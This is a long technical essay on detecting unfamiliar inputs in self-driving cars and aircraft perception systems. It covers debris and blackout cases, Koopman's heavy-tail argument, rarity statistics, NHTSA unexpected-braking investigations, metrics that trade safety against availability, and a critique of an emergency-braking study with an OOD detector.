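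Encounters with debris must be far more common than crashes, since drivers usually steer around an object or roll over it unharmed, and nobody records those encounters. Some debris, such as a strip of tyre on a freeway, is familiar to a well-trained model. The rate also depends on the road. In data from 2011 to 2014, the AAA Foundation found that debris crashes were about four times as likely as other crashes to happen on Interstate highways.

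### Requests for help

A robotaxi that is unsure what to do can ask a remote assistant for help, and the frequency of these requests might serve as a substitute for π. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure in February 2026. All seven refused to give it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued, in a letter published with Interiano's, that the numbers could mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way.

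In its letter in the same collection, Waymo says it tracks requests for assistance by city and time of day, and that the rate per mile has fallen materially. It also says its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, for a fleet that drives more than 4 million miles a week.

These staffing figures put a rough upper limit on how often the cars can get help. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could handle about one request every three miles. The true rate could easily be a hundred times lower, so this limit is of very little use for estimating how often the cars meet something unfamiliar.

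Even the exact number of requests would be a doubtful measure of unfamiliar inputs. Some of Waymo's requests are checks on whether the cabin is clean. More seriously, a car sends a request only when its software detects a problem, so the deer that the model labels a car with 93.6% confidence may never lead to one. A falling rate of requests could therefore mean that the software handles more situations correctly or that it has become more confident about situations it still gets wrong.

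Older counts have similar problems with definitions. The Office of Senator Markey cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements, meaning occasions when the self-driving software was switched off, in more than 600,000 miles. The two figures may measure different things, but nobody has explained the difference.

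### A year's worth in one day

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

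The blackout shows how badly an average can describe events that come in clusters, although dark signals were not a new class of input for the software. Spread over a year at 4 million miles a week, 7,000 dark signals average one per 30,000 miles. A company that had hired assistants based on that average would have had far too few on the day of the blackout. Unfamiliar inputs also reach a fleet all at once when the first snow falls or a street festival fills a district with people in costume.

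### Koopman's two worlds

Suppose a car runs into an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and that its developers fix each kind of surprise after seeing it. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cases, each with a billion miles of testing:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind turns up once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
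| Some surprise turns up once every | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

Two cars start testing with identical safety records of one surprise per million miles, and each meets 1,000 surprises during the test. If the first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, the test turns up each kind about ten times, and the developers can fix them all. If the second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, nearly every one of the 1,000 is different. The developers fix those 1,000 kinds, but 99,000 remain, and the rate only improves to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

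A distribution has a heavy tail when it includes a very large number of very rare kinds. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a tail could defeat any process of driving, failing and fixing. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide. In the later essay he is more certain, and predicts that the industry won't solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future. He adds that developers only ever needed to catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk.

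### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the problem is the rarity of dangerous events, regardless of the shape of the tail. Because these events are rare, most driving data contains almost no information about them, which Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity.

At each step of training a neural network, an algorithm averages over a batch of examples to estimate how to adjust the network. Suppose only a share ρ of the examples is safety-critical, and the ordinary ones add only noise to the average. Liu and Feng prove that, under a further simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be if the algorithm ignored the ordinary examples. If one example in a million is safety-critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. They note that methods for rebalancing uneven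 data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000, whereas the ratios in driving often exceed a million. As cars become safer, safety-critical events also become rarer, which makes further improvement harder.

The result suggests training only on the rare events, which is the first remedy the paper proposes, but someone has to find those events first. The other proposed remedies are models that reason better from little data, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and cars that get into fewer dangerous situations.

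Liu and Feng are probably right that rarity alone makes learning difficult. But the number of different kinds of surprise also matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to rely on repairs. Koopman's two cars meet surprises equally often, yet fixing them helps only the car that meets few kinds.

### What a fleet can learn

One reply to Koopman is that when one car meets a surprise, the whole fleet gets a fix. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional outages. A large fleet also gathers experience quickly. At the rate in Waymo's letter, its fleet covers 100 million miles in about 25 weeks and Koopman's billion miles in less than five years, although Liu and Feng called it impractical to evaluate a car over hundreds of millions of miles.

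This reply works if there are 100 kinds of surprise, but if there are 100,000, a fleet ten times as large would still have met only about a tenth of them after those five years. Koopman's arithmetic may overstate the problem because it assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind, whereas retraining a model on geese may well help it with swans. Retraining may also fail to help even with geese, and Koopman cites Waymo's trouble teaching its cars to stop for school buses in Austin.

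Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, set out the most careful version of the reply. A company watches for unusual situations and near misses and responds before a similar one leads to a loss, but it must show that losses in the meantime are unlikely enough. They point out that this argument must account for edge cases that affect many cars at once. In a blackout, for example, a fix that takes a week would come too late for the other cars caught in it.

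### No events in n miles

Two simple estimates let a developer draw conclusions from a log in which the dangerous event is missing. The rule of three applies when an event has never happened. If it has a probability p in each mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If p were larger than 3/n, that chance would be less than 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p.

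After a million miles without a particular event, a developer can say it probably happens less than once every 333,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. If the event had happened once, the upper bound on its rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts the rate for human drivers at about one fatality per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Koopman's advice to test for three to ten times the interval between mishaps reflects the same arithmetic.

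The rule assumes that p stays constant, but software updates may change it. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update may invalidate earlier experience. If earlier miles don't count, a release that runs for a month on a fleet of Waymo's size has only about 17 million miles of evidence, enough to bound an event's rate at one per 6 million miles. Discarding them is too strict if the update changed only, say, how the car handles parking garages, but outsiders can rarely tell what changed.

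Observations from different cars are not independent when events cluster. For example, a thousand cars driving in one city on the same calm day provide only one day's evidence about blackouts. The natural unit for blackouts is therefore the day, and a full year without one gives an upper bound of 3/365 per day, or about one blackout every four months, no matter how many cars were driving.

Somebody must also notice the event. A crash-free record puts an upper limit on the crash rate, but not on the rate of harmless errors that the system accepts.

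### Kinds seen only once

The other estimate uses the things that did happen. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to the work of Good and Turing, who were trying to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If a log contains N encounters, and f₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about

f₁ / N.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 200 kinds occur only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is 200/10,000, or 2%. This is a reasonable guess because 2% of the logged encounters were of a kind that didn't appear among the other 9,999. *NOVA* (2026) gives general error bounds on the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of logged encounters, or about one percentage point here.

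If unusual encounters happened once every 3,000 miles, a new kind would turn up every 150,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet about 27 new kinds each week.

The estimate can also distinguish Koopman's two cars, whose crash rates look the same. In the test with 100 kinds of surprise, almost none of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of its kind, so the estimated chance that the next is a new kind would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99%. A company can therefore use its own logs to check whether fixing what it has seen is likely to help. The estimate covers all the unseen kinds together and does not show how many there are or how harmful any of them would be.

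How often a car meets something unfamiliar also depends on how "kinds" of input are defined. If the log has one entry for all animals, the first deer after fifty dogs is nothing new, but if the entries are as narrow as "deer at night in rain", almost every encounter is new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. When 14 activities were split by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 78 states, the share of use that fell in poorly covered states rose. Under a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. For a car, it makes sense to separate kinds where the model's behaviour changes, so the number of kinds, like π, depends on the model.

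### A new city

Both estimates hold only if the next mile, or the next encounter, comes from the same distribution as those in the log. This condition fails when the car moves to another city. Koopman's list of local peculiarities includes parking chairs, which residents put on the street to reserve a space, and the "Pittsburgh Left", a habit of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic. A company could not learn how often either occurs in Pittsburgh by driving in Phoenix, however many miles it logged there.

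Suppose that 15% of unusual encounters in the new city are of kinds that don't exist in the old one, and the rest are as before. The chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02, or about 17%, while the estimate from the old log is still 2%. More driving in the old city would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 17%. The rule of three has the same problem, because driving a million miles in a desert city without meeting a snowplough puts no limit on how often a car will meet one farther north. For anything that depends on the place, n has to be counted from zero in the new city.

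The developers can collect a log in the new city, with a human driver at the wheel, and keep separate estimates for each city and season. Each estimate then uses data from fewer miles and has a wider margin of error. Until the log has grown, they have to set the monitor's threshold using a largely guessed base rate.

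## Weighing missed detections against false alarms

A developer who can only guess the base rate may prefer a strict monitor that rejects anything doubtful, but a car that brakes or stops after every rejection can also cause harm. There is already evidence of this from ordinary cars, many of which have automatic emergency braking. These systems apply the brakes when cameras or radar indicate an imminent collision, but they sometimes brake on an empty road.

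### How needless braking causes crashes

The danger comes mainly from behind. Suppose the next driver copies every speed change of the car in front, but t seconds late. If the car in front slows by Δv, the gap between the two shrinks by

Δv · t.

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, this gives:

| Car in front | Gap lost |
|---|---|
| Slows by 5 mph | 11 feet |
| Slows by 15 mph | 33 feet |
| Stops from 44 mph | 97 feet |

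A driver following 60 feet behind avoids the car in the first two cases and hits it in the third. Drivers who brake harder than the car in front do better than the formula predicts, and drivers looking at a phone do worse. The cost of a rejection, C in the risk formula, therefore depends heavily on the fallback. A car that stops and stays put, as more than 1,500 Waymo cars did during the San Francisco blackout, can also delay the traffic behind it.

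### Investigations of unexpected braking

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, can open a preliminary evaluation of a suspected defect and upgrade it to an engineering analysis if it wants to look deeper. It has been receiving complaints about unexpected braking for years. In 2019 it was examining the Nissan Rogue, after more than 840 complaints and reports of 14 crashes and five injuries, according to Claims Journal (2019). Five later cases are:

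| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes reported | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (695,000) | 25,900 | None | Closed 29 June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA, plus Honda's own reports | 47 | Engineering analysis opened 15 April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport (295,125) | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened 17 January 2025 |
| Daimler trucks (about 250,000) | 347 | 24 | Information request sent 27 April 2026 |
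| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz (421,078) | 376 | 4 | Recall filed 18 May 2026 |

The Tesla case had by far the most reports and no known collisions. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes cars that typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The braking came from cruise control and other driver-assistance features separate from Tesla's emergency braking. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and the cars did not come to a stop. A following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would have lost 22 to 44 feet of following distance, which most highway drivers can spare. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it added that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

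The truck case looks more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 13 reports alleging an injury and one involving a fatality, although the agency has not established that needless braking caused them. Daimler told investigators that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph. Even if that is true, the crashes could come from the rare longer activations. The investigation was still active in spring 2026, when NHTSA asked Daimler for more data in its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

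The larger Honda investigation covers 2017–2022 CR-Vs and 2018–2022 Accords, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024). autoevolution (2024) reproduces the agency's document with the opening date. NHTSA counted 93 injury incidents in addition to the 47 crashes. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system and its limits, and gave the same explanation for the smaller case in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). Many owners in both cases said dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal.

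The rate of false alarms cannbe calculated from the reports or the crashes, because nobody has published how often the systems braked needlessly. Crashes make up about 1% of the Hyundai reports and 7% of the truck reports. Drivers are more likely to report a crash than a fright, so the share of needless brakings that end in a crash is probably lower. The documents do not describe any out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor in these vehicles, but they are relevant because a monitor that triggered hard braking after rejecting an input would expose following drivers to the same danger.

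### The pressure to make a system less sensitive

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai says that its camera software was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes and could therefore brake earlier than drivers expected. The four reported crashes were rear-end collisions, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai responded to complaints by retuning the software to match drivers' expectations of when the car should brake and how close it should get to the vehicle ahead.

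Hyundai tested the new threshold on tracks in California and South Korea, but in the filing it gives no estimate of how many frontal crashes the old setting had prevented or how many the new one will fail to prevent. The change may still be right, since drivers may switch off a system that annoys them, but an outsider cannot tell without those estimates.

Complaints push designers to make the system less sensitive. A driver notices every needless stop and can report it the same day. If a less sensitive system brakes too late for a pedestrian, the evidence comes only with a crash, and investigators must then work out whether the old setting would have avoided it. Uber added its one-second delay before hard braking because it, too, was worried about false alarms.

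A lower rate of complaints can be misleading. NHTSA found that the OnGuard braking system had a significantly lower claim rate than Daimler's Detroit Assurance systems on the same truck models. OnGuard may be better at telling hazards from harmless objects, or it may simply brake less readily. The agency's comparison does not include missed hazards.

Complaints about Tesla fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, but NHTSA also noted that complaints tended to arrive around recalls and press coverage, so fading publicity may explain part of the fall. In October 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of the opposite kind of error at Tesla, which it closed in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as the software's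 failure to detect when poor visibility had degraded its view of the road and to warn the driver. Making a system less ready to react would reduce complaints about false alarms but could make missed detections worse.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To keep both sides of the trade in view, Guerin and colleagues define three measures. They give each situation a safety score S and a mission score M, where M measures how well the car gets on with its journey. They then compare the model alone, the model with its monitor, and a perfect model:

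- Safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)
- Residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S with the monitor)
- Availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the simplest version, S is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. Each of the three measures is then a share of all inputs.

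Suppose a model reads 1,000 traffic signs and gets 50 wrong. Monitor A rejects 30 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. Its safety gain is 0.030, its residual hazard 0.020 and its availability cost 0.080. Monitor B rejects only 10 of the wrong answers, for a safety gain of 0.010, so A looks three times as good by that measure.

The scores can also reflect how much each error matters. Reading a 30 limit as 20 is a mild error, whereas reading a stop sign as a speed limit could kill someone. Suppose that 45 of the 50 errors are mild, with a harm of 0.1 each, and five are severe, with a harm of 1. If A catches 30 mild errors and B catches five of each kind, the result is reversed:

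| | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.0030 | 0.0065 |
| Monitor B | 0.0055 | 0.0040 |

### When one false alarm ends the drive

Guerin and colleagues also used a driving simulator to show how much the choice of scores matters. In the simulated scene, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an object detector and a simple monitor. The monitor checked for low contrast and for bounding boxes that appeared suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times, corrupting the images with smoke, sun flare, noise and other disturbances.

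| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors when judged frame by frame, with a modest number of false alarms, but over whole drives it prevented only half of the accidents and cut availability by 80 percentage points.

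The two availability costs differ because in this simulation a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the 220-frame run. If false alarms occurred in 6.5% of frames at random, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, and the car would stand still for nearly all of the remaining 205. A real car could drive on once the alarm ended, so the 80% overstates the lost availability for a car that recovers quickly, but it is a reasonable indication for one that has to wait for a remote assistant.

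False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another test, a drone that had lost track of its position had to choose a landing zone, and a monitor rejected zones that seemed unsafe. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when zones were assessed individually, but only about a third when the measure was where the drone came down, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left no safe alternative. If the monitor rejected every zone, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. A self-driving car has a similar problem if it rejects a correct view of the road and its only fallback is to stop in a fast lane.

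### Three monitors for an aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues used these measures in their 2026 study of runway detection. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, with an availability cost of 0.311, meaning they discarded 39% of the detector's correct answers. Besides the OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors, the series included an operational design domain (ODD) monitor, which checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the specified limits for landing.

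The separate results show how the price rises as monitors are added, per 1,000 images:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Correct answers lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 46 | 159 | 3.5 |
| OOD | 41 | 150 | 3.7 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 66 | 1.7 |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 74 | 203 | 2.7 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 3.2 |

Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught 23 more errors and rejected 108 more correct answers. If every rejection does the same harm, whether or not the answer was right, adding the monitor is worthwhile only when an accepted error does more than about six times that harm. That condition seems easy to meet for an aircraft about to land, but a pilot who loses four correct readings in ten may have little use for the system. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

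About half of the lost availability comes from the operational design domain (ODD) monitor, and it is debatable whether its rejections are false alarms. The detector was right, but the aircraft was outside the system's specified limits, so a regulator might require the rejection anyway.

On deliberately corrupted images, the OOD monitor sometimes reached a residual hazard of zero. With medium noise, its safety gain was 0.600 and its availability cost was 0.400. These add up to one, which means the monitor rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. If 1 image in 100 were this noisy, the noisy images would add only 0.004 to the overall availability cost. Ordinary images would add almost 0.15, so the false alarms a developer has to reduce are those on ordinary images.

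### An emergency brake with an OOD detector

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, combine both kinds of failure in one number. Their simulated car has a camera and two neural networks that process the same images. One is YOLOv7-tiny, a small and fast object detector, and the other is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. The car brakes if the first detects a vehicle or pedestrian or the second flags the image as OOD.

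They consider two harmful events. If the car fails to brake for a hazard, it may crash head-on, so this event has a severity of 3. If it brakes without a hazard, another vehicle may hit it from behind, which has a severity of 1. The risk per frame is

R = 3 · P(missed braking) + 1 · P(needless braking).

The researchers calculate these probabilities with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful event and works back to the failures that could produce it. The car misses braking only if both networks fail, meaning that YOLO misses the object or finishes too late, and the OOD detector raises no alarm or finishes too late. A false alarm from either network is enough to cause needless braking.

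Even a correct OOD alarm can cause needless braking. If the detector flags heavy rain on an empty road, the alarm is correct, but the car brakes when there is nothing to avoid.

When both networks finish in time, the fault tree leads to two short formulas. Let h be the share of frames that contain a hazard, y the share of hazards that YOLO overlooks, z its false alarm rate on frames without a hazard, and r the share of frames on which the OOD detector raises an alarm. Then

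P(missed braking) = h · y · (1 − r)

P(needless braking) = (1 − h) · [1 − (1 − z)(1 − r)].

Raising r makes missed braking rarer and needless braking more common. These formulas also assume that the two networks' results are independent, which matters a great deal.

### Two networks on one processor

Both networks have to take turns on the same small graphics processor, an Nvidia Jetson Nano. At four frames a second, they share 250 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 44 mph travels about 16 feet. If a network misses the deadline, the system discards its work and takes no action based on it.

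Larger images help YOLO find distant objects but take longer to process. A slower OOD detector may be more accurate but leaves YOLO less time. Yuhas and Easwaran searched for the best pair of designs that used no more processor time on average than the best version of YOLO alone. In the pair they selected, YOLO's images shrank from 192 × 192 pixels to 160 × 160, and the OOD detector received images of only 64 × 64 pixels. The detector compressed each image into 50 numbers and monitored the one that responded most strongly to rain. Another detector, which reconstructed the image and measured the error, missed too many deadlines.

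| Setting | Minimum risk | Average use of the processor |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO alone, 4 frames a second | 0.6337 | 92.5% |
| Both networks, 4 frames a second | 0.2104 | 92.3% |
| Both networks, 3 frames a second | 0.2735 | 66.5% |
| Both networks, 5 frames a second | No workable design | – |

A good OOD detector can thus make a car less safe if it takes processing time that the object detector needs, and accuracy tests of either network do not measure this effect. The result for three frames a second is odd. Any pair that finishes within the 250 milliseconds allowed at four frames a second also finishes within the 333 allowed at three, so the search should have found a design about as good. The difference of 0.06 probably comes from chance in training and in the search, so small differences in risk are weak evidence that one design is safer than another.

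### What the fall in risk means

Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3% in their abstract, which matches the absolute difference (0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233). By the study's own figures, risk fell by about 67% relative to its original level, so the abstract understates the improvement.

The remaining risk is far too high for a real car. More than half of it comes from needless braking, which has a severity of 1, so the car brakes needlessly on more than 10% of frames. At four frames a second, that is over 1,500 frames an hour.

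The comparison with YOLO alone may also be uneven. The published formula for YOLO alone counts every missed deadline as missed braking, even if the road is empty, while the formula for the combined system counts a missed deadline only when a hazard is present. If the researchers calculated both risks as printed, part of the improvement comes from this difference in counting. How large a part depends on how often YOLO alone missed its deadline, which the paper doesn't report for the winning design.

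The study counts any vehicle or pedestrian in an image as a hazard that the system should brake for, even a car parked across the street. A simulated town with traffic may have many frames with hazards. Yuhas and Easwaran do not state the share of these frames, h, but it matters because a car that braked on every frame would never miss a hazard, and its risk would be 1 − h. If h were above 79%, constant braking would have a lower risk than the winning design.

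### Independent networks and independent frames

Yuhas and Easwaran treat the two networks as independent on the grounds that they are trained separately. But heavy rain can still make YOLO miss a pedestrian and trigger the OOD detector at the same time, and the detector is useful because its alarms are linked to YOLO's errors in this way.

Leaving it out means that, in the formulas above, every extra alarm changes the risk by the same amount, whatever causes the alarm. A detector that went off at random would therefore get the same risk as one that recognised rain, if both raised the same number of alarms. The best alarm rate would be either zero or 100%. If the published risks come from these formulas, as the paper indicates, they do not measure how well the detector picks out the frames on which YOLO fails.

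An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose that 80% of frames are rainy and the networks behave as follows:

| | Rainy frames | Dry frames |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards YOLO overlooks | 30% | 5% |
| Frames with an OOD alarm | 95% | 5% |

On average, YOLO misses 25% of hazards and the detector raises no alarm on 23% of frames. If these failures were independent, both would occur on 5.8% of hazards (25% × 23%). Calculating rainy and dry frames separately gives only 2.2%, so assuming independence makes the detector look worse than it is in this example.

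Assuming that the two networks fail independently can also make the detector look better than it is. A rain detector would not necessarily react to a deer on a sunny day, and YOLO, which recognizes only vehicles and pedestrians here, may miss it too. The networks then fail together more often than the assumption predicts.

Yuhas and Easwaran also assume that results are independent from one frame to the next, although they acknowledge that rain rarely changes between frames. This assumption does not affect the average risk per frame, but it does affect the risk over a whole drive. A pedestrian who is in view for two seconds appears in eight frames. If YOLO has an independent 25% chance of missing her in each frame, the chance of missing her in all eight is about 1 in 65,000. If the same rain hides her throughout, the chance could be close to 1 in 4.

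False alarms can persist as well. Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (August 2025) warned truck owners that emergency braking may engage at one overpass near Louisville. The problem affects only the southbound side, which the company recommended avoiding. A false alarm rate averaged over all roads would not show that a truck crossing this overpass daily may face the same danger each time.

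### A drier road with fewer hazards

The simulated dataset has ten levels of rain, from none to 90%, with 5,000 images at each level. The researchers trained both networks on images with no rain or 10% rain and treated the other eight levels as OOD. If they measured the risk on the whole dataset, π was 80% per frame. The paper doesn't say which mix of rain levels the published risks come from, but it warns that the result is invalid if the test data and the road have different distributions.

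The invented rates from the last example can show what a more realistic mix would do. Assume again that 80% of frames are rainy, that 80% contain a hazard, and that YOLO raises no false alarms. The risk is then 0.600 without the detector and 0.206 with it, close to the published 0.6337 and 0.2104, although many other combinations of rates would also come close. The next two rows keep both networks as they are and change only the road:

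| Rainy frames | Frames with a hazard | Risk without detector | Risk with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.600 | 0.206 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00016 | 0.059 |

Making rain rare removes almost all of the benefit, because there are few rainy frames for the detector to help on. When hazards are rare as well, the risk with the detector is more than 350 times the risk without it, because nearly every frame has nothing to brake for, yet the detector still raises an alarm on about 6% of frames.

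A severity ratio of 3 to 1 is also doubtful, because it compares types of collision and most needless braking does not cause one. Suppose every missed hazard causes a crash three times as severe as a rear-end collision, and 1 in 100 instances of needless braking causes a rear-end collision, roughly the share of Hyundai's reports that involved a crash. Missing a hazard is then 300 times as harmful as braking needlessly. If only 1 in 1,000 caused a collision, the ratio would be 3,000. On the road in the last row, the detector reduces total harm only if the ratio is above about 11,000.

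A better detector would not be enough. Even if it never raised an alarm on a dry frame, the car would make an emergency stop whenever it rained, so the required ratio would still be about 3,300.

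## How detectors work and what surveys report of their performance

Yuhas and Easwaran tuned the detector in their emergency brake to rain, a disturbance they had picked in advance. A car on a public road also needs to detect objects its designers did not anticipate. Researchers have proposed dozens of detection methods, each relying on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones.

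### What the surveys cover

Most surveys of these methods deal with camera images. The exception is *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022), which lists 25 methods for cameras, 10 for radar, five for combined sensors and four for lidar. Two later surveys cover pixel-by-pixel segmentation: *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) and *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025). The table compares them with two general surveys.

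| Survey | Scope | What counts as unfamiliar | Sensors | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Driving | Any "corner case", including bad weather and risky behaviour by other drivers | Camera, lidar, radar | Sensor faults, single-pixel anomalies, adversarial attacks |
| Shoeb and colleagues | Obstacles on the road | Unknown classes, but not rare versions of known ones | Camera | Benchmarks with pasted-in objects |
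| Zhao and colleagues | Segmentation for driving | Pixels of classes missing from the training data | Camera | Lidar and radar |
| *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Machine learning in general | Mainly new classes | Mostly images | Anomalies that only the context or a group reveals |
| Lu and colleagues | Machine learning in general, sorted by access to the model | New classes | Images, some with text | Wrong answers on familiar inputs |

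What a survey can report about a detector depends on its definitions. Bogdoll and colleagues count heavy rain as an anomaly, but Shoeb and colleagues do not count a pedestrian in heavy rain as out-of-distribution (OOD), because the class is known. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should handle changed conditions and new classes together. Hodge and colleagues review the same methods for use in safety assurance.

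### Scores from the model's own output

The cheapest detectors reuse the raw scores, or logits, that the model has already computed. The deer's scores of 5, 2 and 1 gave the same softmax probability as a real car's scores of 12, 9 and 8, but two other formulas tell them apart:

| Score | Deer | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 12 |
| Energy, −log(e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + e^(v₃)) | −5.07 | −12.07 |

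The maximum logit is the highest raw score. Energy combines all the scores, and a lower energy indicates a more familiar input. Both depend on how high the scores are overall, which does not affect softmax probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the maximum logit also helps when a model has been trained on several similar classes, because softmax splits the probability among them. If a delivery truck scores 10 for both "truck" and "bus", neither probability can exceed 50%. The truck then looks less familiar than the deer by softmax probability, even though its maximum logit is twice as high.

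Raw scores, however, have different ranges for different classes. Suppose real cars score about 12, give or take 2, and real cyclists about 6, give or take 1. A deer mislabelled as a car with a score of 5 then looks almost as familiar as a typical cyclist. A method called standardised max logits subtracts the predicted class's average score and divides by the spread of that class's scores, which gives −3.5 for the deer and 0 for the cyclist.

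ODIN still uses softmax, but it divides the logits by a large number, called the temperature, and alters every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. That probability tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that the resulting score may no longer measure confidence in the label.

Developers can use all of these scores except the standardised version without access to the training data, which helps if a carmaker buys its perception software from a supplier. But if the network gives the deer a raw score of 12, none of them will detect the mistake.

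### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The networks usually agree on familiar objects but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, because their training did not force their answers to match on those. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running a single network several times on the same image, with random parts switched off each time.

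What matters is the disagreement, not how uncertain the average answer is. In this invented example, two networks choose between "car" and "cyclist", and entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

| | Probability of "car", network 1 | Probability of "car", network 2 | Entropy of the average | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, distant cyclist | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Deer | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

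The cyclist is familiar but hard to make out, and a third network would probably give the same answer. Shoeb and colleagues write the total uncertainty as the disagreement between the networks plus the average entropy of the individual networks, but add that the two parts are often hard to separate in practice. Running a network several times per frame also takes time that a car may not have.

### Density and reconstruction

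A density model estimates how probable each input is among familiar ones, and the monitor rejects inputs with a low density. One of the first such methods for street scenes used a normalising flow, a network that can calculate densities. The flow estimated the density of the segmentation model's features, the internal values from which that model computes its output.

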